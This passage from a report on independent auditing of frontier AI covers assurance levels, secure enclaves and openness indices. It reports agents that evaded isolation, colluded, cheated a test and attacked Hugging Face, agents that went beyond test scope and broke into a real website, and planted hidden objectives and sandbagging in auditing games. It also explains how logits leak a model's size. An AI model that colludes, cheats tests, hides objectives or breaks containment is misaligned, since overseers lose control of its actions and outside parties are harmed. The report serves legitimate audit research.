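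In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose going beyond testing models to auditing the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They argue that public transparency can't be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and experts have to interpret the rest. Auditors would see confidential records, interview staff and publish conclusions that others could rely on, much as financial auditors do. They published the proposal alongside the launch of AVERI, which a former head of policy at OpenAI created, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

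Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

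These levels measure something different from AL1 to AL3, because an evaluator could have access to activations and gradients for two months and still give limited assurance if the company had supplied a different model from the one it planned to release.

### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

Companies have real reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report supported by Google, lists seven security risks, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation ends. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another.

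Even numbers that look harmless can reveal something about a model's design. To choose the next token, a typical language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × h

Here h is a list of d numbers that the model computes from the prompt, and W is a fixed table with one row for each token. Each list of scores may contain 200,000 numbers, but across all prompts the lists can vary in only d independent directions. Anyone who collects more than d lists can therefore count the directions and learn d, which indicates the model's size. With a small correction, the method also works for log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite it as a risk of grey-box access.

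A company can reduce such risks by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators run a fixed set of operations remotely. They might send a test for deception and get back one score per prompt, without seeing the weights. For more sensitive work, evaluators can work in a secure room. Casper and colleagues suggested both approaches in 2024. But if the company runs the servers, evaluators have to trust that it ran their test on the right model and reported the results accurately.

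Secure enclaves could reduce how much a company and an outside evaluator need to trust each other. An enclave is a protected area inside a processor, where the hardware encrypts the memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The two sides first agree on the software that will run there, and the chip computes a hash of that software and signs it. Each side checks the signature before releasing the key to its own material (the company's weights or the evaluator's test questions). The software runs the test and outputs only what the two sides have agreed to share. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining this hardware with a standard interface for examining a model's internals and with controls on everything that leaves the enclave.

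The controls on outputs are hard to get right because they have to protect the model's design without blocking useful evidence. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale. A signature can show which file the evaluator tested, but showing that the company's customers use the same file would require matching signatures from the servers behind the product.

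### METR's six days at OpenAI

Investigators who arrive after an incident have an advantage over evaluators because they know what to look for. In summer 2026, two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that hundreds of agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with one another and joined the attack while looking for ways to cheat on a test.

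METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance. Six resembled questions METR had earlier proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the published report about what the agents did, but little about whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

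OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Selecting evidence this way can give investigators an incomplete picture even if the company hides nothing. After METR pointed out the selection's limits, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more material, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, plus more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR substantially expanded and revised its report as a result.

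METR could partly check whether the final set of transcripts was complete. It picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The check is useful because it compares two separate records of the same events, but both records came from OpenAI, and METR relied on the company's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts.

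Other limits were practical. The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and barred even its own researchers from using it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had been involved in the incident. METR saw no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. METR took no payment, but this work used about $400,000 in free credits, 400 times a typical grant from the researcher programmes.

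METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty verbatim quotations, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The public report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this, but they at least have the investigators' own judgement of whether the redactions removed anything important.

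### Independence and depth

In an unusually frank footnote, METR says that it depends on good relationships with companies and worried that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Any investigator in this position would probably face the same problem, because they know, even without being threatened, that a company that dislikes their report can decline to invite them again.

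The outsiders who are given the most access to a closed model usually also depend most on the company's goodwill. Researchers who download open weights don't have this problem.

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to weaken this dependence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest that national authorities accredit evaluators. Accreditation would help most if companies also had to admit any accredited evaluator, or if someone else chose the evaluator. Otherwise a company could still pick the most accommodating one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few organisations can do this work,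 so there would also be few accredited evaluators at first.

Safe harbours would mainly help researchers who have no contract. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test a system in good faith, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that a workshop on outside evaluation called for these protections. Brundage and colleagues support them for researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, provided the protections don't leave a gap in liability when someone causes harm.

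A safe harbour is difficult to offer because a good-faith test of a safeguard can look exactly like an attack. A company could ask researchers to register first, but it would then be choosing its examiners again. An independent body could keep the register instead. A safe harbour would let more people try to break a model through queries without fear of losing their accounts. That would be a clear improvement on the current researcher programmes, but testers would still see only outputs.

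Greater access can also put people outside the company at risk. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a review of how outsiders test its models' hacking abilities, after incidents at two evaluators (OpenAI, 2026). UK AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and turned off OpenAI's cyber filters. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. Irregular, a security company, had meant to keep its test offline but misconfigured it, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

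OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of tests, how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and what it expects evaluators to do about isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. Some such rules are necessary, but both incidents happened under the conditions evaluators need to measure what a model could do in an attacker's hands. If OpenAI alone decides when those conditions are acceptable, it will have more control over tests meant to check its own claims. It planned to discuss shared practices with national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers, who could instead agree on containment rules for every company's models.

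## Which questions need which artifacts together

Developers seldom give outsiders everything, so outsiders need to know which artifacts each question requires. Auditing games are the closest thing to a controlled test of which artifacts are needed. In these games, one group of researchers trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and a second group tries to identify the misbehavior without being told what it is. Because the first group knows the answer, it can measure how much each kind of access helps.

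### Human teams looking for planted behaviour

Marks and colleagues ran an influential early auditing game, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how training scored its answers, then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

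The game showed that auditors can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show what access they need. With three successes in four attempts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Comparing teams with different access is even harder. If three teams had full access and one had less, the team with less access would be the only one to fail one time in four, even if access made no difference and each team was equally likely to be the one that failed. The teams cannot play again because they now know the answer.

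A game at UK AISI was harder, because the auditors also had to recognise innocent models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' activations. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three innocent models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

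Training was still the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct worked answer restored full performance in both models that had been holding back. But the same training sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Contracts that promise "white-box access" might not cover this method. Brundage and colleagues define white-box access as access to weights, activations and architecture, and list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access.

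The auditors could eventually do most of what a downloaded copy of the weights allows, but they did not know how the other team had trained the models. The fine-tuning data would probably have quickly exposed the two models trained to answer worse in some conditions than in others, since that behavior had to come from the data. Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rates because they had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five from a practice game.

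### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit as often as researchers like. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and opposing specific laws on AI, and trained four versions of a model for each, making 56 in all. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained every model, either mildly or more strongly, not to confess when asked.

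The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Its three best tools used only the model's outputs. One gave the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format (58.0%). Another had the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third wrote the opening words of the model's answer (51.6%). In each case, a helper model generated many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

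Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger training. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3% because models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

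Auditors may still need weights. Anyone with the weights can remove the chat format or write the start of a model's reply, which users of an ordinary chat app can't do. Some of the poor results also came from the agent rather than the tools. In one case, a tool correctly linked a model's activations to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the hidden behaviour, which was cheating on programming tests. A better auditor might have followed the clue. The models' internals may also be unusually easy to interpret, because researchers planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of training.

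None of the 13 sets of tools in AuditBench included the training data. For the models trained on documents, that data was 40,000 texts about fictional tests in which the model showed the behaviour, so anyone who had read a few of them would have known what to look for. A real developer's data would rarely describe a fault so plainly. Still, AuditBench only compares ways of examining a model without its training data, and does not test what auditors could find with both.

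### Comparing data with model access

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) makes that comparison. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a copy of the company's model on their own data, and a customer can abuse this service to remove the model's safeguards. The researchers made eight harmful models and five harmless ones this way, then had an AI agent audit each model 20 times with each kind of access. The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that caught them when the agent was allowed to raise false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of harmless ones.

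| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard safety test of the model | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data and questions to the model | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The data, questions and a safety test adapted to the data | 47.7% | 57.6% |

Some of the harmful models behaved normally unless a request had a special form. The agent learned that form from the data, then used it on the model to see what happened. It needed both in these cases, because odd-looking data may be harmless and an ordinary safety test never triggers the behaviour.

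More access did not always help. The agent did slightly worse with the data and questions than with the data alone. When the researchers gave the agent in the table's last set-up a tool that summarised the whole dataset, detection fell from 47.7% to 4.2% at the stricter threshold but rose slightly at the looser one. The stricter figures are fragile because a 1% false-alarm rate across 100 audits of harmless models is just one false alarm.

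Detection improved more when another agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a verdict. With the same data and questions, the detection rate rose from 20.3% to 50.7% at the stricter threshold, so much of what these artifacts could reveal had gone unnoticed the first time.

### An audit of power-grid models

In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Nair (2026) looked for faults that, unlike those in auditing games, were not planted by researchers, and they say which artifacts each finding needed. They studied models that estimate how much each generator on an electricity grid should produce to meet demand cheaply without breaking physical limits. These models are faster than the exact calculation they replace.

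Renumbering a grid's connection points or listing its components in another order doesn't change the grid, so it shouldn't change a model's answer. Peng and Nair devised 13 tests of this kind and ran them on 17 models and variants. All 17 failed at least six.

For 15 of the 17, they needed only code or a description of the design. They built the models with random, untrained weights and checked whether the design guaranteed the same answer however someone wrote down the grid. A single failure proves that it doesn't. But testing random weights can't show what a trained model has learned, and training might have removed the fault.

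Testing whether training removed the failures required the trained weights, which were available for two models, GridSFM-Open and LUMINA, and the exact preprocessing, which turns a file describing a grid into the numbers the model expects. Training did not remove any of the failures by the study's overall measure, and it usually made the discrepancies larger. For GridSFM-Open, listing the same rows in a different order typically changed the cost of the predicted generation by 23.4%. Because these predictions broke physical limits, a grid operator would not have paid that exact difference.

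Because Peng and Nair had both the code and the weights, they could also look for the cause of the discrepancies. They compared the values GridSFM-Open computed at each stage and found that the discrepancies began in the preprocessing, before the numbers reached the trained network. One cause was a bug that made the program count lists of power lines instead of the lines in them. When the researchers renumbered one grid and then substituted intermediate values matched to the original, the discrepancy almost disappeared. With some other rewritings, much of it remained.

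Easily overlooked preprocessing details can ruin an audit. In a separate experiment, Peng and Nair trained models, some of which used coordinates that software calculated from the grid. Switching that calculation from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor, while keeping the same weights, raised the average error about sevenfold. An outsider who had the right weights but not this detail could easily have blamed the model for the error.

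Peng and Nair think a hosted model could replace the weights for checking whether answers stay consistent, provided the company documents the inputs and outputs and keeps the version fixed. That seems right for the 13 tests, but queries alone would not have located the bug. With a hosted model, evaluators with private tests also risk having the company train on their questions. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise that they won't.

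For closed models, Peng and Nair suggest that developers run the public tests themselves and publish signed results. A signature would show that nobody had altered the results afterwards. Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer ran the tests properly.

### Five questions and their smallest sets

There is no agreed list of which research needs which access, and Solaiman and colleagues said in 2025 that working this out needed more research. But the evidence on individual artifacts is good enough for a rough table of five common questions.

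| Question | Smallest set of artifacts | Where this is too simple |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model reproduce a given book? | Weights | Sampling from a hosted model can also prove that it can, but usually at much greater cost |
| Was illegal material in the training data? | Training data | If the dataset contains only links, some of the files will have gone |
| Did contamination raise a test score? | Weights and training data | These give an estimate, and proof for a reported score would require retraining without the contaminated items |
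| Did an agent earn its score? | Evaluation logs | Measuring how much a shortcut added takes a second run |
| Did training grade the model's reasoning? | Training recipe | The written recipe may be wrong, so an auditor may need records of the run |

Outsiders can answer one of these questions with the weights alone, one with the training data alone, and three with both. No other pair lets them answer more than two. A developer who judged each artifact only by what it reveals on its own would rate weights, data, logs and the recipe equally, and could easily miss the most useful pair.

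The count depends on which questions are chosen and treats them as equally important. Code alone is not enough to answer any of these five, but it would come first for someone asking what rules a social media feed applies. Someone worried about a model that hides its intentions may care more about the last question than about the other four together.

Contamination is the clearest example of a question that needs two artifacts together. Spiesberger and colleagues needed Olmo 3's training data to find reworded test questions that the model had already seen, and its weights to measure how training on such questions changes its score. They also needed both for a control, in which they fine-tuned the model on the training items that most resembled questions in the MuSR reasoning test but did not duplicate them. Its score barely changed, so similarity of topic could not explain the gain from real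 duplicates.

The table simplifies the question about graded reasoning most, because "the recipe" understates how much a developer would have to disclose. Before OpenAI discovered its grading mistake, its written recipe would presumably have been wrong on this point, so an outsider would have needed the training software and the records of what each grader received.

### Complements and substitutes

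In *Informational Substitutes*, Chen and Waggoner (2017) give a general way to describe how pieces of information combine, measuring the value of information by how much it improves a decision. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is worth less once they have the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither reveals much about rain on its own, but rain is likely when the two are close.

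The same definitions work for artifacts. Let V be how well an auditor can answer a question with a given set of them. Artifact A then has two values:

A on its own = V(A) − V(nothing)

A added to B = V(A and B) − V(B)

Two artifacts are complements if having one makes the other more useful, and substitutes if it makes the other less useful. In the table of five questions, weights and data are complements for the contamination question, since neither alone can answer it. Evaluation logs partly substitute for a copy of the model and the test software, because an outsider with the model and software can rerun the test. For the power-grid models, a hosted version can substitute for the weights in a consistency test but not in a search for the bug.

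Whether two artifacts are complements can also depend on how the auditor will use the answer. In Egler and colleagues' results, fine-tuning data and model access are complements when measured by the share of harmful models caught at a 1% false alarm rate. Random guessing would catch 1% of harmful models, and the fine-tuning data alone raises this to 23.1%, a gain of 22.1 points. For an auditor who can already run the standard safety test, getting the data and adapting the test to it raises detection from 19.4% to 47.7%, a gain of 28.3 points.

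At a 5% false alarm rate, the data adds 38.1 points on its own but only 28.2 for an auditor who already has the model, so the two become substitutes. The exact figures mean little with so few harmless models. The reversal still makes sense, because an auditor who tolerates false alarms can act on suspicious-looking data alone, while one who must be nearly certain has to confirm the suspicion on the model.

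An incomplete release can be much less useful than its size suggests, because some questions need two artifacts together, and publishing one may achieve almost nothing until the other is available. When either artifact would answer the question, the developer can publish whichever is easier or safer to disclose. For example, a company that fears misuse of its weights could publish logs of its agents' test runs instead, and outsiders could still check whether the agents earned their scores.

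Chen and Waggoner also prove the standard result that extra information never makes a perfectly rational decision-maker worse off on average. The AI auditors were not perfectly rational, since the agents in AuditBench and in Egler and colleagues' study sometimes did worse with more information. Human auditors with limited time can be distracted too, as Taylor and colleagues' team was by odd but harmless behavior in the innocent models. The available artifacts therefore set an upper limit on what auditors will find, and auditors may find less.

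### Whether anyone looks

*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) distinguishes three ways to define openness. A definition can list properties of a release, such as a public dataset. It can list actions the release allows, such as studying or modifying the model. Or it can name the effects people hope for, such as independent audits. Most definitions of open AI list properties or actions, on the assumption that the effects will follow.

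Releasing a model's weights, code and data together may not be enough for people to adapt it. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) imagine an organisation that releases all three for a language model in a minority dialect, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The release has every property an open model should have, but the community that speaks the dialect may be unable to pay for the computing power to adapt the model, may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to, or may lack the money to maintain their version. Some of these obstacles, such as the price of chips, are outside the developer's control. The example is fictional, so it is not evidence of how often such failures happen.

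Their argument is stronger for autonomy than for scrutiny. A community gains autonomy only if many of its members can use the model, whereas one capable team can audit a model on everyone's behalf. Paris and colleagues are right that most people could not properly study an AI system even with every component and good documentation, but those people can still benefit from an audit, just as they benefit when an engineer checks a bridge design they couldn't check themselves. Such a team can often afford the computing, as Spiesberger and colleagues could when they searched Olmo 3's data.

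Incentives may be a bigger obstacle, because most people who download a model want to use it rather than check it. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community of people who run models on their own machines. Members wanted privacy, models that don't change without warning, fewer refusals and cheap experiments. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 through the cheapest API. Some insisted that an open model must come with its data and code, but others saw little use in them because they could never afford to retrain the model, and one called the source of language models "economically useless".

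Members still scrutinized models in useful ways. They asked whether developers had picked flattering benchmarks, reported that highly praised models failed their own tests, and pooled measurements of how much compression harms a model. Nearly all of these checks need only the weights. The study covers popular threads up to January 2025 and did not try to measure auditing, so it can't show how common such checks are. But it suggests that people will test a model's abilities for their own reasons, and that searching its training data probably takes someone with a research grant or a lawsuit.

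Paris and colleagues suggest that if the definition of openness included being audited, developers would have a direct incentive to get audits. Such a definition would reward developers for making their releases easy to examine, but it would also make a model's status depend on other people's interest in it. A small university's fully documented model might never count as open because nobody had audited it, while a large company could pay for a lenient audit. It would be safer to record separately what a developer has released and who has examined it.

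Someone must also be able to act on a finding. LAION-5B stayed available for more than a year after a user reported a suspicious entry, whereas Ai2 corrected its training data after learning of the leaked logic puzzles. For GridSFM-Open, Peng and Nair propose four repairs but have not tested a repaired model. The network may have adapted to the faulty inputs, so correcting the code alone could make its predictions worse. Each repair should therefore come with further training and a new accuracy check. Anyone with the released files and enough computing power could attempt this, but only the developer could if the model were closed.

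## How openness indices score the artifacts

Few people have time to go through a model release file by file, so several groups publish schemes for assessing how open a release is. The Model Openness Framework and the Open Source AI Definition set requirements that a release has to meet, while the European Open Source AI Index, the Artificial Analysis Openness Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index award points.

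These schemes can disagree sharply about the same developer. IBM scored 95 out of 100 for Granite 3.3, the highest score the Transparency Index has ever given. The European Open Source AI Index's August 2026 listing ranks the later Granite 4.0 as less open than gpt-oss, although OpenAI said very little about how it trained gpt-oss. The change of version may explain part of this, but the two indices also count different things.

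### Classes and a pass mark

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (White et al., 2024) has three classes. The lowest requires the final weights, the architecture and documentation that includes evaluation results. The middle class adds code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the highest adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The framework separates completeness (what the developer releases) from openness (what the licences allow), as Kalra (2025) explains in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*.

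A model needs every component that its class requires, so a developer can't make up for missing training code with an excellent model card. This rule suits questions that need several artifacts at once. But the classes also follow a fixed order of release, so a developer that published its whole training corpus but kept the weights private would not reach even the lowest class.

The Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative released in October 2024, is a pass/fail test. According to Kalra, a model passes if its developer releases the weights, the training and inference code, and "data information" on terms the Initiative approves. Data information means detailed documentation of where the data came from and how the developer processed it. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself.

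That exception is the most disputed part of the definition. Its defenders argue that developers can't lawfully publish some data, such as the medical records behind a diagnostic model, and that requiring publication would disqualify any model trained on such data. Critics reply that data shapes a model at least as much as code does, so a model without its data is like a program with part of its source missing.

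A good description of the training data may be enough for someone who wants to build a similar model, but it usually isn't enough for someone checking up on the developer. Spiesberger and colleagues could not have found the reworded test questions in Olmo 3's training data from a description of its sources, and *Dated Data* showed that developers' stated cutoff dates can be badly wrong. But requiring everyone to publish raw data would encourage more releases like CommonPool, which included passports and credit cards. Separate labels for documented data and data that outsiders can examine would be more informative than a single pass mark.

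The definition can also exclude a model for reasons that hardly affect scrutiny. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) found that the developers of BloomZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, had released its training code and documented its data in great detail. But the licence for its weights forbids certain harmful uses, and the Initiative doesn't approve licences that restrict use. BloomZ therefore fails the definition, even though auditors can examine it more thoroughly than most models and the European index ranks it third.

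### Open-washing and Mozilla's sixteen releases

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term "open-washing" for taking credit for openness while withholding the critical details of training. Their main example is Llama 2, which Meta called "open source". Meta released scripts for running the model and, behind a consent form, the weights, but not the training code or data. They also describe "release by blogpost", in which a company announces a model with a table of flattering benchmark scores and no paper for reviewers to check. They surveyed 40 supposedly open text generators, and roughly the bottom third shared little beyond weights.

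They compare this to fair trade coffee, where they say multinationals adopted the label and then diluted the standard. EU law gives companies another reason to want the open-source label by exempting open-source models from some duties. Liesenfeld (2025) made the same accusation against Mistral, which had published the weights of Mistral Large 3 but not its training data.

It is fair to criticize a company that says "open source" and means only the weights. But Liesenfeld and Dingemanse undervalue weights when they call releasing them alone "homeopathic openness" and describe them as the most inscrutable part of a system. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1's weights, which revealed more about the training data than Meta's descriptions of it do.

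Mozilla's finding that none of sixteen notable open releases included a data recipe comes from a table in the September 2026 edition of its report. The table marks each release "yes", "partial / gated" or "no" on each point. But the table's key lists the ten points of the Initiative's older definition of open source software, which cover matters such as redistribution and source code but not training data. The finding about data recipes makes sense only under the newer definition for AI.

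The sixteen models are also not a fair sample of what exists. Mozilla's introduction praises a fully open Swiss model, which presumably isn't among them. The table is therefore better evidence of what prominent developers choose to do than of what is possible. Models look more open when judged by their licences. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that this doesn't mean they meet its AI definition.

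### Fourteen equal dimensions

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also founded the European index, which they run with colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands. In their 2024 paper, a model gets 1 point for each dimension on which it is open, 0.5 if it is partly open and 0 if it is closed, and every dimension counts equally. The European Open Source AI Index lists 14 dimensions:

- Five cover the main artifacts: data and weights for the base model, data and weights for the model that people use, and training code.
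- Six cover documentation: code documentation, hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet.
- Three cover access: a software package, an API and the licences.

Documentation therefore accounts for six of the 14 points and training data for two. A peer-reviewed paper earns as much as the entire pretraining dataset. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weights for simplicity and suggest giving data more weight when people need to know exactly what it contains.

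Blankvoort explains that the index also gives a full mark for data for any one of several disclosures, so a list of sources can earn the same mark as the full dataset. The index links each judgement to public evidence, so readers can check what was disclosed.

The top four models in August 2026 were, in order, YuLan-Mini (from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China), Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo 3, which had been second in December 2025. A small revision can easily reorder the top of the list because a partial mark is worth half a point.

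### Working out an Artificial Analysis score

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Openness Index on 1 December 2025. It gives each model 0 to 3 points on six components, adds them up and converts the total to a percentage:

score = 100 × (sum of the six components) / 18

Artificial Analysis scores pretraining and post-training data separately, then averages the two scores, according to its *Openness Index Methodology*. Each of the two models below got the same score for both kinds of data, so its average is a whole number.

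| Component | What earns 3 points | OLMo 3 | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | Anyone can download them | 3 | 3 |
| Weights: licence | No meaningful limits | 3 | 2 |
| Data: access | All the training data is available | 3 | 2 |
| Data: licence | No meaningful limits | 1 | 1 |
| Method: disclosure | All key technical details | 3 | 3 |
| Method: code | Full training pipeline, with commercial use allowed | 3 | 1 |
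| Total out of 18 | | 16 | 12 |
| Score | | 89 | 67 |

Some of these differences matter to auditors. Nvidia described all of Nemotron's data but released only part of it, and named the software frameworks it used without publishing the full pipeline. However, the only two points OLMo 3 lost were for requiring commercial users of its data to credit the source, which doesn't affect someone searching the data for private records. If Ai2 had restricted OLMo 3's weights to research, the model's score would have fallen to 72, although a university team could have run the same experiments.

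The scale also scores hosted models generously. In the specification, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 two of the three points for access to weights because its API shows everything the model writes, even though nobody outside Anthropic can download the weights.

### Two releases with the same score

Suppose one developer publishes a model's weights under a permissive licence but keeps the training data private. A second developer keeps the weights private but publishes all the training data under a licence that requires attribution. It also offers an API that shows all of the model's output. Both give some technical details and name the frameworks they used.

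| Component | Public weights, private data | Hosted model, public data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: access | 3 | 2 |
| Weights: licence | 3 | 0 |
| Data: access | 0 | 3 |
| Data: licence | 0 | 1 |
| Method: disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Method: code | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Score | 50 | 50 |

Two releases could both score 50 on an openness index but let auditors check very different things. If the first included the model's weights, researchers could calculate how likely the model is to recite a book, study its activations or fine-tune it to bring out a hidden ability. If the second included the training data but not the weights, they could search the data for passports, abuse images or copies of test questions, but they could only query the model.

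Adding up points also ignores that some checks require more than one artifact. If the first developer published its data under the second developer's licence, it would gain four points whether or not its weights were public. But outsiders would need both the data and the weights to measure how much leaked test questions raise the model's scores. The European index has the same problem, since it gives two points to weights and two to data regardless of what else is available.

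### Why the Transparency Index average fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on what they disclose about their most important model, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it. The index leaves out non-profits such as Ai2.

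Only one indicator is about open weights, so a company can score well without releasing its weights, or poorly even if it does. Writer, whose flagship model is closed, scored 72. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release weights but scored 32, 31 and 26.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. But only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. The team deliberately made some stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

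The companies had changed too. The published scores allow a rough breakdown of the fall.

| Companies | Year | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 in the 2024 edition | 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that appear in both editions | 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine | 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 in the 2025 edition | 2025 | 41 |

Among the nine companies that can be compared, the average fell by only five or six points. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 and lowered the overall average by more than eight points. The rest of the fall came from losing five companies that had averaged in the low sixties.

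The new indicators could explain all of the fall in the nine companies' scores, or very little of it. They may also have lowered the newcomers' scores, but nobody knows how those companies would have scored on the old indicators. To find out how much of the fall came from the new indicators, someone would have to score the 2024 disclosures against the 2025 indicators.

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the index's team had to write Anthropic's and Mistral's. Companies that write their own reports often reveal things that an outsider couldn't find. In 2025 they averaged 54, compared with 25 for the others, though secretive companies are probably also less likely to write one. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, while the average for the other eight fell by only one or two.

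Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training dataset in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Mistral's flagship model went from open weights to closed. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Meta's score fell by 29 points. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16. These individual changes are much better evidence of how companies' openness changed than the 17-point drop in the average, most of which came from scoring a different set of companies.

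### Credit for logs and researcher access

None of the five schemes gives specific credit for publishing evaluation logs, and only the Transparency Index covers researcher programmes.

| Scheme | What it covers about evaluation | Evaluation logs | Access for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | Results, test code and test data | No | No |
| Open Source AI Definition | No separate requirement for results | No | No |
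| European Open Source AI Index | Evaluation as part of the model card | No | Only a public API |
| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | Nothing | No | Only a public API |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Results, code and prompts for repeating tests, overlap between training and test data | No | Credits, specialised access, safe harbour and outside testing before release |

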